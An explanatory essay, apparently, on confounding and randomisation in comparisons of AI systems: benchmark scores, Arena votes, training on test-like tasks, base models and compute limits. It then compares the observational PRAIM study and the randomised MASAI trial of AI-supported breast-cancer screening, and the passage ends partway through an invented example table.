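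Suppose A is 8 points better than B at coding and 4 points worse at everything else. Writing and debugging code made up 26.4% of tasks in the launch week, so A would be 0.8 points behind overall. For a software company whose work is 90% coding, A would be 6.8 points ahead. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of the mix of tasks, not a hidden cause. The company should use the coding ranking or reweight the results to match its own work, but it still has to assume that Arena's coders resemble its own.

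Developers may also tune their models to suit Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a critique of privately run evaluations, warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an automatic judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen in live voting. A similar gain in live voting would be a real improvement for Arena's users, but perhaps for few other people.

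## Published benchmark scores and what each developer brings to them

Agent Arena normally gives each job to one agent. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, every agent usually attempts every task. In this crossed design, nobody chooses which agent gets which task, so that choice can't confound the comparison. Sharing tasks balances difficulty and every other task feature exactly, while assigning tasks at random would balance them only on average.

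### Why shared tasks give a more precise comparison

Take the 1,000 tasks from the first example, half easy and half hard, with success rates of 90% and 50% for A and 85% and 45% for B. If a coin flip sends about 500 tasks to each agent, the variance of the gap between their scores is

0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 500 = 0.000875

which gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. If both agents attempt all 1,000 tasks, the variance is

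(0.21 + 0.2275 − 2c) / 1,000

where c is the covariance, which measures how far the two agents' results rise and fall together from task to task. Each agent's success rate is 20 points above its own average on easy tasks and 20 below on hard ones, so c = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The standard error falls to 1.9 points.

Much of that improvement comes from doing 2,000 runs instead of 1,000. With 500 shared tasks, which take 1,000 runs like the random split, the standard error is 2.7 points, only slightly below the split's 3.0. Sharing tasks helps much more when the agents tend to fail on the same ones. If the 700 tasks A solves include all 650 that B solves, c is 0.195 and the standard error with 1,000 shared tasks is 0.7 points.

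The same agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, using three models and two harnesses. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck, and repeating each task several times reduces that risk.

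Developers sometimes don't run their models on every problem in a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 334 of 477 problems, its published score is 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### What shared tasks leave uneven

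A developer chooses the training data, harness, computing resources and test settings for its model, and several of these can raise the model's benchmark score by themselves. The developer is then a common cause, because it determines both which model is listed under a given name on the leaderboard and how well that model is prepared and equipped.

A buyer who wants the developer's whole package for work just like the benchmark's can take a published score more or less at face value, but a researcher can't do the same when judging whether a new pretraining method works or whether one model is more capable in general.

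### Practice at the kind of task being tested

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of the tests during training. A developer might add question-and-answer material to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Researchers agree that training on the test questions themselves is wrong, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard these other practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

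They tested 56 base models (models that have learned from a large body of text but have had no later fine-tuning) on two benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K sets mathematical problems that take several steps. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices at about that time, and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

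Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same pretraining computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them all again. The MMLU material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the GSM8K material was about 600,000 math problems.

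| Comparison | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer and older models, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from an experiment on the older models alone, in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the models and compared them with the originals. A copy differs from its original only in the practice it has had, so the comparison is good evidence that practice can produce gaps as large as those between older and newer models. The difference disappeared when both the copies and the originals were then fine-tuned.

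Equal fine-tuning doesn't make the models' total practice equal, since the newer ones still have more. The method works only if further practice eventually stops helping. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than the newer ones, as we would expect if the newer models were already close to that point. The adjusted scores still rose steadily with pretraining computation, and the formula explained 99% of their variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, so the fine-tuning didn't simply push every model to the same score regardless of its ability.

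In the GitHub records, adjusting for the number of commits was risky because human help can lead to more commits. Practice is in a similar position, because it is one of the ways newer models came to differ from older ones. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the amount of practice themselves instead of looking for models that happened to have had the same amount. Their result can therefore be clearly interpreted as the gap that remains once every model is well practised.

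The original gap probably arose mostly because the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests, not because they had memorised test questions or knew more. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as options A to D, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

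Equal practice also changed the comparison between developers. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2, and a third family, Pythia, did no better than guessing on either benchmark. After fine-tuning, all three followed much the same curve. Practice alone can therefore account for a lead of 19 points, but these models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how much practice raises the scores of today's models.

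### Why checking for leaked questions isn't enough

Developers now have more systematic ways to train models towards a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to pick similar documents from a pool more than a thousand times larger. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so a search for copied questions would probably find none.

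*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a careful search for leaked test questions. It compares 1,535 training tasks for agents that work by typing commands with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a search can rule out leaks, but it can't show how much of an agent's score comes from having practised on tasks of the same general kind.

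Averaging over many tests doesn't remove the problem either. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard as an election with the tests as voters, and examines how many tests a developer must train on to move its model up. If a model trails its rival by 3 points on each of ten tests, it takes the lead in average score once its gains total more than 30 points, however they are spread across the tests. The older models in the experiment above gained 22 points on GSM8K from fine-tuning, so gains of that size on two tests would be enough.

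Giving every model the same practice requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that uses one example from the benchmark and then reinforcement learning on the rest. Earlier work found that model rankings often differ a lot between related benchmarks and agree more after every model receives the same fine-tuning. The new method had a similar effect. This result is encouraging, but agreement is only indirect evidence that a ranking is fair, because two benchmarks could also agree if fine-tuning turned both into tests of how quickly a model learns. Outsiders can retrain a model only if its developer lets them, which rules out many of the strongest models.

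### The base model as a common cause

Most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, are fine-tuned versions of somebody else's base model. If we compare two fine-tuning recipes, the base model can easily confound the result.

The base model Qwen2.5-14B scores 29% on the leaderboard's hard mathematics test, and Llama-3-8B scores 5%. Suppose two recipes have no effect, but people apply the first to Qwen 80% of the time and to Llama 20% of the time, and the second the other way round. Models made with the first recipe will average 24.2% and those made with the second 9.8%, so the first will appear about 14 points better despite having no effect.

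In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by analysing each base model's descendants separately. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but that column often names another fine-tuned model instead. They therefore had to trace the ancestry themselves, which they managed for 3,360 of 4,576 models.

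For each of the eight most popular base models, researchers worked out which combinations of the six benchmark scores varied most among the models derived from it. The patterns were nearly identical for five of the base models and clearly different for the other three. Pooling all the models would have mixed these patterns.

Jin and colleagues then looked for a causal structure behind the scores, assuming that a few hidden capabilities linearly influence one another and the scores. Their algorithm separates independent sources of variation within each base model's descendants, then searches for a single ordering of capabilities that fits every group. It found three capabilities, with general problem-solving affecting instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. This structure fits the descendants of four base models well, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama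 3. They say their causal conclusions apply only to those four.

There is a little experimental evidence that training a model to follow instructions also improves its mathematics. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned base models directly on IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction-following. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score rose from 12% to 50%, but its mathematics score stayed at 5%. The two Qwen models gained 3 and 5 points in mathematics.

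The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the base model. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B score an average of 6 points higher in mathematics than their base model, while those of Qwen2.5-14B score an average of 26 points higher than theirs. Developers chose the tuning recipes for these versions, so the difference may partly reflect better recipes for Qwen. Even so, it would be unwise to report one figure for what instruction-tuning adds. Jin and colleagues recommend that studies name the exact base models they used.

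### Six points from computing resources alone

The limits of the computer an agent works on affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement. A's advantage over B is only 5 points, so B could score higher if A were tested under strict limits and B without any.

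The score increased because fewer runs failed from infrastructure errors and because the agent could use the extra memory to solve more problems. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often when a program briefly used too much memory and the system shut it down. Tripling the limits cut these errors to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. With plenty of memory, the agent could install large software packages and run heavy tests, which let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

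Equal resource limits don't guarantee a neutral comparison. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Whoever sets the limit therefore helps decide which of these models scores higher.

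The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it didn't measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless they know the settings matched. Its measurements cover only its own models.

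Terminal-Bench's organisers have changed the benchmark in response to problems like these. Terminal-Bench (2026) altered 28 tasks in version 2.1, and scores rose most where earlier failures had come from outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or unclear instructions. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose limits generous enough not to affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. Some unevenness remains, because Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length, and the organisers hadn't switched on a setting for longer outputs that might have helped.

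### Deciding what belongs to the agent

A harness can be either a confounder or part of what we want to compare. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to declare a "candidate boundary", which separates what is being compared from its surroundings, and a "condition policy" for handling everything outside that boundary. Any important difference outside the boundary that isn't varied on purpose is a confounder.

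| Question | What may differ | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better in a given harness? | The model | Harness, tools, memory handling, computing resources, scoring |
| Which complete agent is better? | The model and its own harness | Tasks, outside services, resource limits, scoring |
| Does a result hold under other conditions? | The conditions, as declared in advance | The model or agent |

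If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness, the gap is evidence of how the models compare under that harness. If each developer supplied its own harness, the gap is evidence of how two products compare, and the better product may contain the weaker model. Zhu and colleagues want separate rankings for models and products. They also point out that a shared harness may suit one model better than another.

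A benchmark update can introduce another difference if a leaderboard mixes scores from before and after it. Terminal-Bench now requires agents to repeat their runs whenever the tasks or resource limits change, but not when only the grading changes, since the organisers can regrade the old runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest running some agents on both versions. If these agents' scores all shift by about the same amount and their order stays the same, readers can treat the two versions as a linked series.

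### What can replace a random draw

The usual remedy would be to assign training histories to models at random. This is impossible for finished commercial models, because their training is over and its details are mostly secret. Training new ones from scratch would be extremely expensive. There are also few leading developers, so even if they agreed to use randomly assigned training data, the groups would be tiny and the chance differences between them would be large.

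Evaluators can still hold the settings equal, as Terminal-Bench does with time limits, which deals with the differences they know about. They can also intervene on every model in the same way, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, which reduces differences in past practice even if no one knows what that practice was. Some experiments are easier with software than with people, because researchers can copy a base model and train the copies differently, so that the same model receives both treatments.

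Evaluators can easily randomise servers, starting times, task order and random seeds (the numbers that determine an agent's chance choices). Suppose scores are 3 points lower in the afternoon than at night. If an evaluator tests agent A every afternoon and agent B every night, A's true 5-point advantage will look like 2 points. If a program instead picks each run's starting time at random, the time of day adds a little noise but no bias. If an agent remembers earlier tasks, the evaluator should also randomise their order or use a fresh copy of the agent for each task.

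### Is a careful plan better than a random draw?

Evaluators who know which servers are fast could divide them fairly among the agents instead of assigning them at random. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, argues that a good plan of this kind generally gives more accurate results than random assignment. *Curse of Control* (2016) traces a version of this argument to 1969.

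Kasy's main example has four units whose recorded feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The units could be servers, with the number measuring speed. The score is the server's speed, plus 1 if the agent is A, plus random noise with variance 1. We run A on some servers and B on the others, and estimate A's advantage as the difference between their average scores. The expected squared error of this estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias.

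If A gets the two middle servers and B gets the slowest and the fastest, both have an average speed of 1.5, so there is no bias and the expected squared error is 1. If A gets the two slowest, the bias is −2 and the expected squared error is 5. Assigning two servers to each at random will sometimes produce this second division, and the expected squared error is 2.7. In general, the expected error of a random draw is the average over all the assignments it could produce, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. So the best single assignment is at least as good as any random draw.

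This relies on what we know about the servers. The two middle ones, or the two slowest, could also share an unnoticed fault that lowers every score by 2.

| How the agents share the servers | No fault | Fault in the middle two | Fault in the slowest two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two each | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Random within the slower pair and the faster pair | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, middle two against the other two | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

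The fixed plan is the best of the three in two cases and the worst in the other. Kasy accepts that the ranking of assignments depends on how the scores arise, and proposes averaging over the possibilities, weighting each by how plausible it seems beforehand. Kasy also shows that if the units are independent draws from the population of interest, an assignment based only on recorded features introduces no confounding once we compare units with the same features. Four particular servers in one data centre may not be independent draws from that population.

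People can disagree about which faults are plausible, and Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) defend random assignment for such cases in *A Theory of Experimenters*. In their model, an experimenter runs a trial to decide whether to adopt a treatment, and wants the decision to look good both to themselves and to a sceptical audience whose members have different beliefs. The experimenter gives weight λ to their own expectations and 1 − λ to those of the least satisfied audience member.

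Banerjee and colleagues assume that for any fixed assignment, somebody in the audience holds beliefs under which the data couldn't settle the decision. They write ξ for the success rate that this person expects to lose as a result. Any fixed plan then falls short of the ideal decision by more than (1 − λ)ξ, no matter how large the trial is. The best random design falls short by at most 1/√N, where N is the number of participants. So random assignment must win once

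1/√N < (1 − λ)ξ

In Banerjee and colleagues' illustration, ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter cares equally about the audience and their own beliefs, the right-hand side is 1/16, and random assignment is certain to be better with more than 256 participants. If the audience gets only a tenth of the weight, the threshold rises to 6,400 participants. Kasy's conclusion holds when the sample is small and the experimenter mainly trusts their own judgement, because a fixed plan is then usually best. Banerjee and colleagues' example of such an experimenter is the head of a private company deciding whether to adopt a new technology.

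Kasy also considered worst cases and still found no benefit from randomising. The two papers disagree because Kasy chooses the worst case after the draw, when we already know which servers each agent got, so the draw can't protect against it. Banerjee and colleagues instead treat the audience's doubts as fixed before the draw. That seems closer to how people judge a published experiment in advance, although a critic who sees an unlucky draw afterwards may reasonably complain about it.

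Their practical advice is more similar than their theories. Kasy suggests drawing many random assignments and keeping the one with the lowest expected error, and notes that the best of 500 draws has a better than 99% chance of being in the top 1% of all assignments. Banerjee and colleagues accept a moderate number of redraws because the loss of protection grows very slowly with the number of draws, K, and is at most 2√(ln K / N). They warn against redrawing until the balance is nearly perfect, since so few assignments would then be acceptable that the plan is effectively fixed.

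The dispute over randomising hardly matters for the tasks in a benchmark, because a crossed design gives both agents every task. It matters for servers and starting times, where the case for randomising is strong because rival developers and buyers are sceptical of published scores, and a benchmark with repeated runs can easily include thousands of runs. An evaluator can still keep most of the balance by starting both agents on the same task at the same moment on two similar servers, and flipping a coin to decide which agent gets which server.

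## AI in breast screening, chosen by radiologists or assigned by lot

Two agents can attempt the same benchmark task, but a woman who attends breast screening gets only one decision about whether to call her back for more tests. Researchers therefore usually compare different women to find out whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). In a large German study, radiologists chose which women's images to read with AI, while a Swedish trial used a random number generator to decide. Radiologists detected more cancers with AI in both studies.

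Both countries normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany, if either reader sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy. The recall rate is the number of women recalled per 1,000 screened. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. The detection rate is the number of women per 1,000 screened whose cancer the screening finds. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round.

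### What the radiologists saw before they chose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study, PRAIM. The study covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could use either their ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara. After exclusions, 260,739 women were in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

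The AI viewer tags about 57% of examinations, the least suspicious ones, as "normal". If a radiologist judges an examination unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, a "safety net" marks the region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from this viewer. In 59% of the AI group, only one reader did.

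The "normal" tags appeared in the worklist before the radiologists chose a viewer. During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. This was convenient because the AI viewer could list normal examinations one after another, but at first it couldn't enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once, a feature that helps with suspicious cases. Notes made in one viewer also didn't display properly in the other, which made consensus conferences awkward.

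Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers in 262,055 tagged examinations (0.2 per 1,000) and 2,836 in the other 199,763 (14.2 per 1,000). They used AI for 59% of the tagged examinations and 53% of the others. Even if AI had no effect, this difference in use would have produced detection rates of about 5.9 per 1,000 with AI and 6.7 without. In a similar illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, a gap of five percentage points in the use of AI creates a false difference of 13.6% in detection.

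### Two adjustments that pull in opposite directions

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the normal tag and for the "reader set", the particular radiologists who read the examination. They published enough counts for us to calculate the effect of adjusting for the tag alone. We compare the groups separately among tagged and untagged examinations, then weight each result by how common that kind of examination is. All figures below are per 1,000 women.

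| Adjusted for | Detection with AI | Detection without | Recall with AI | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Normal tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Normal tag and reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The breast cancer detection rate was 8% higher with AI before adjustment, 23% higher after adjusting for the tag, and 17.6% higher after adjusting for both the tag and the readers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

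The difference in recall rates changes even more with adjustment. The AI group had 16% more recalls in the raw figures and 28% more after adjusting for the tag, but 2.5% fewer after adjusting for the readers as well (interval −6.5% to +1.7%). Apparently the radiologists who used AI most also tend to recall more women. If nobody had recorded who read each examination, AI would have seemed to cause a large increase in recalls. Part of the change after adjusting for the readers may have another explanation, because Eisemann and colleagues' method also changes how much each examination counts.

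### How the weighting works

For each examination, the researchers estimated the propensity score e, which is the chance that the examination would end up in the AI group, given its readers and its tag. Under overlap weighting, each AI-supported examination gets weight 1 − e and each control examination gets weight e.

Suppose one pair of radiologists uses AI for 90 of its 100 tagged examinations. Those 90 each get a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 each get 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9. A pair that uses AI for 50 out of 100 contributes 25 to each group, and a pair that always uses it contributes nothing. Every combination of readers and tag therefore has the same total weight in both groups, and the pairs who split their work most evenly get the most weight.

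This is a sensible way to deal with failures of positivity. Of the 547 reader sets, 160 never appear in the AI group and 62 never appear in the control group, so 325 can be compared directly. But the 17.6% then applies mainly to radiologists who switch between the two viewers, and may not hold for those who always or never use AI.

The researchers had planned a different analysis but changed it after learning how the radiologists chose when to use AI. They tried several methods on simulated data, and only the one they adopted was both unbiased and precise enough. On the real data, other kinds of weighting gave similar results, as did comparing examinations with the same readers and the same tag. Adding age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist left the estimate at 17.6%.

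### What could still be hidden

The causal diagram has two main back-door paths between the choice of viewer and detection:

choice ← normal tag ← cancer → detection

choice ← readers → detection

Cancer is the hidden common cause here, since nobody knows who has it when the radiologist picks a viewer. Eisemann and colleagues describe the tag as a proxy for cancer. Adjusting for an imperfect proxy usually removes only part of the bias, as with the difficulty labels that were right 80% of the time. But if cancer influences the choice of viewer only through the tag, adjusting for the tag blocks that path completely, even if the tag is often wrong.

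However, cancer might also influence the choice through the images themselves. The group depended on where a radiologist submitted the report, not where they first opened the examination. A radiologist who noticed a suspicious shadow in the AI viewer might have moved to the ordinary software to enlarge it, which would put a likely cancer in the control group for a reason that the tag doesn't capture. The researchers excluded one examination because the radiologist submitted the report from the other viewer after the safety net had appeared. That suggests late switching was rare, but the safety net appears only after a radiologist has judged an examination unsuspicious, so it wouldn't detect a switch prompted by a suspicious shadow.

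Time pressure could be another common cause. On a busy day, the same radiologist might prefer the viewer with the quick list of normal examinations and also miss more cancers. The diagram includes radiologists' skill and their attitudes to AI, but not the day or the hour. Both biases would make AI look worse than it is. But AI could also look better than it is, if radiologists mostly tried the new viewer when they had time to spare.

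The imbalance would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. Suppose AI has no effect on detection, and careful readings find 7 cancers per 1,000 while hurried ones find 5. To produce the adjusted rates of 6.7 and 5.7, 85% of readings in the AI group would have to be careful, against 35% in the control group, even among examinations with the same readers and the same tag. That seems unlikely to me, but a milder imbalance could easily account for part of the difference.

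The researchers' own checks can't settle whether confounding remained. They ran their analysis with a placebo in place of AI, found an effect of 0.8%, and concluded that there was none. But the interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, and a bias of 11% would be more than half of the reported effect. The placebo test also relied on the model's assumptions, so it couldn't detect a cause that the model leaves out. The data agreed with all 12 statistical independences that the diagram implies, but diagrams with extra hidden causes may fit just as well.

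Eisemann and colleagues concede that radiologists' choices biased the raw comparison and that an observational study always risks confounding, but they call their findings "both unbiased and robust". Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper, and three of the authors are Vara employees with stock options. In their favour, Eisemann and colleagues published the data and code.

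The safety net provides some evidence that doesn't rely on the adjustment. Its alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. Radiologists then changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, which is too strong, because the second reader might have caught some of them. A radiologist who expects an alert may also look less carefully the first time. Even so, very likely at least some of the 204 cancers would have been missed without the AI.

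### A random draw for the women and a die for the radiologists

In the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a radiographer took each woman's images, and the hospital's image archive then assigned them to AI-supported reading or standard double reading with equal probability (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the assignment. Her risk of cancer, the look of her images and the radiologists' opinions of AI couldn't influence it.

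The radiologists knew which group they were reading because the procedures differed. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read standard examinations (1 to 3) or AI-supported ones (4 to 6), so a radiologist who favored AI couldn't choose to read only AI-supported examinations.

The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were to read the images without the marks first. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

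*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 105,934 women who entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, and these examinations had standard readings instead. The researchers correctly kept these women in the AI group for the analysis. They excluded only 19 women in total.

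AI-supported reading found 338 cancers in 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), and standard reading found 262 in 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% interval 9% to 51%). Recalls were 8% higher, which could be chance, and false alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248, compared with 109,692).

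Random assignment shows that the AI-supported procedure as a whole caused the extra detections, but not how much came from the marks, the instructions, or radiologists paying closer attention because they knew an examination was high-risk. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to affect attention in this way. A hospital that used the same software without the rest of the procedure might get a different result.

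### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, because some would never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are a better measure of what screening misses, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would result in too many interval cancers, since one radiologist instead of two would read most of the mammograms.

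The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading. This set the non-inferiority margin at a ratio of 1.20, and the whole 95% interval for the ratio had to lie below that margin to show non-inferiority.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cases. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly.

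The trial didn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, since its result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more (p = 0.41). Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction that AI achieved, and the radiologist it quotes, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, calls it clinically relevant, which a real reduction of that size would be.

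Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031). With about 82 and 93 interval cancers, the calculation is

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI, and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without

Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity would therefore have risen even if many of the extra cancers had been harmless.

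The kinds of cancer that AI found in MASAI are somewhat reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into the surrounding tissue, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that hadn't spread. In PRAIM, by contrast, cancers still confined to the milk ducts made up 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no figures for interval cancers and expected to need two to three years of follow-up. The radiologists' choices could confound those figures as well.

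### Why agreement is weak evidence that the adjustment worked

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on AI | Radiologists | Random number generator |
| Women | Aged 50 to 69, 12 German sites | Aged 40 to 80, four Swedish sites |
| Radiologists | 119 | 16 |
| AI system | Vara, updated during the study | Transpara, one version |
| Readers with AI | Two, one or both using AI | One, or two for the highest risk |
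| Detection per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Increase in detection | 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) | 29% (9% to 51%) |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 (adjusted) | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

The Swedish result can't show whether the German one is right, because the two studies measured different things. Vara's safety net and Transpara's risk scores could have different effects even on the same women, and German radiologists recalled about twice as many women to begin with. The adjusted German estimate of 17.6% would be badly biased if the true effect there were 10% and exactly right if it were 17.6%, but in either case it would be 11 points from the Swedish figure.

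The estimates are also too imprecise for a strict test. Dividing PRAIM's ratio of 1.176 by MASAI's 1.29 gives 0.91, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.11. Even if the studies had been identical in every other way, PRAIM's ratio could be anywhere from 25% too low to 11% too high. Adjusting for the normal tag alone gives an increase of 23%, which is closer to MASAI's result than PRAIM's published estimate. That closeness is not a reason to prefer the 23% figure, because it ignores differences between radiologists.

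Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) are more suspicious of PRAIM. In their review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, they rate the certainty of MASAI's evidence as moderate and that of the non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, as very low. They find an average increase of 22% across five non-randomised studies, against 13% across three randomised or paired studies (in a paired study, the same images are read with and without AI). They argue that confounding would produce this pattern.

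The randomised trial does deserve more trust, but the pattern is weak evidence of confounding in PRAIM. The 13% estimate has an interval from −17% to +55%, and the review advises against using it. The studies behind it used AI in different ways, including as a replacement for a radiologist. MASAI, the only randomised trial among them, found a larger increase than PRAIM. The review also notes that radiologists who opted for AI may have differed in experience from those who didn't. Adjusting for the reader set addresses much of that concern, because it compares the same radiologists with and without AI, but it doesn't account for what changed between one radiologist's readings, such as how busy they were.

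PRAIM still gives screening programmes information that MASAI doesn't. It included five makes of mammography machine and seven times as many radiologists, and it shows how radiologists use the software when nobody tells them how. Some used it mainly to get through the easy cases, which MASAI's assignment rules prevented. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that their MASAI results come from one country's programme, one AI system and one make of machine. But only MASAI can show the effect of the reading procedure it tested, and only it has results for interval cancers.

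### A trial that randomises the freedom to choose

Neither study measures how much the radiologists' choices biased the German comparison. A trial could measure this by asking the first reader of each examination, after they see the worklist, which viewer they want. A program would record the answer, then randomly assign the examination to one of three arms: AI for both readers, no AI for either, or whatever the first reader asked for.

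In an invented example, radiologists want to use AI for 60% of examinations, mostly the less suspicious ones. With AI, they find one more cancer per 1,000 examinations, whether or not they wanted to use it.

| Cancers found per 1,000 | AI assigned | No AI assigned | Reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wanted AI (60%) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
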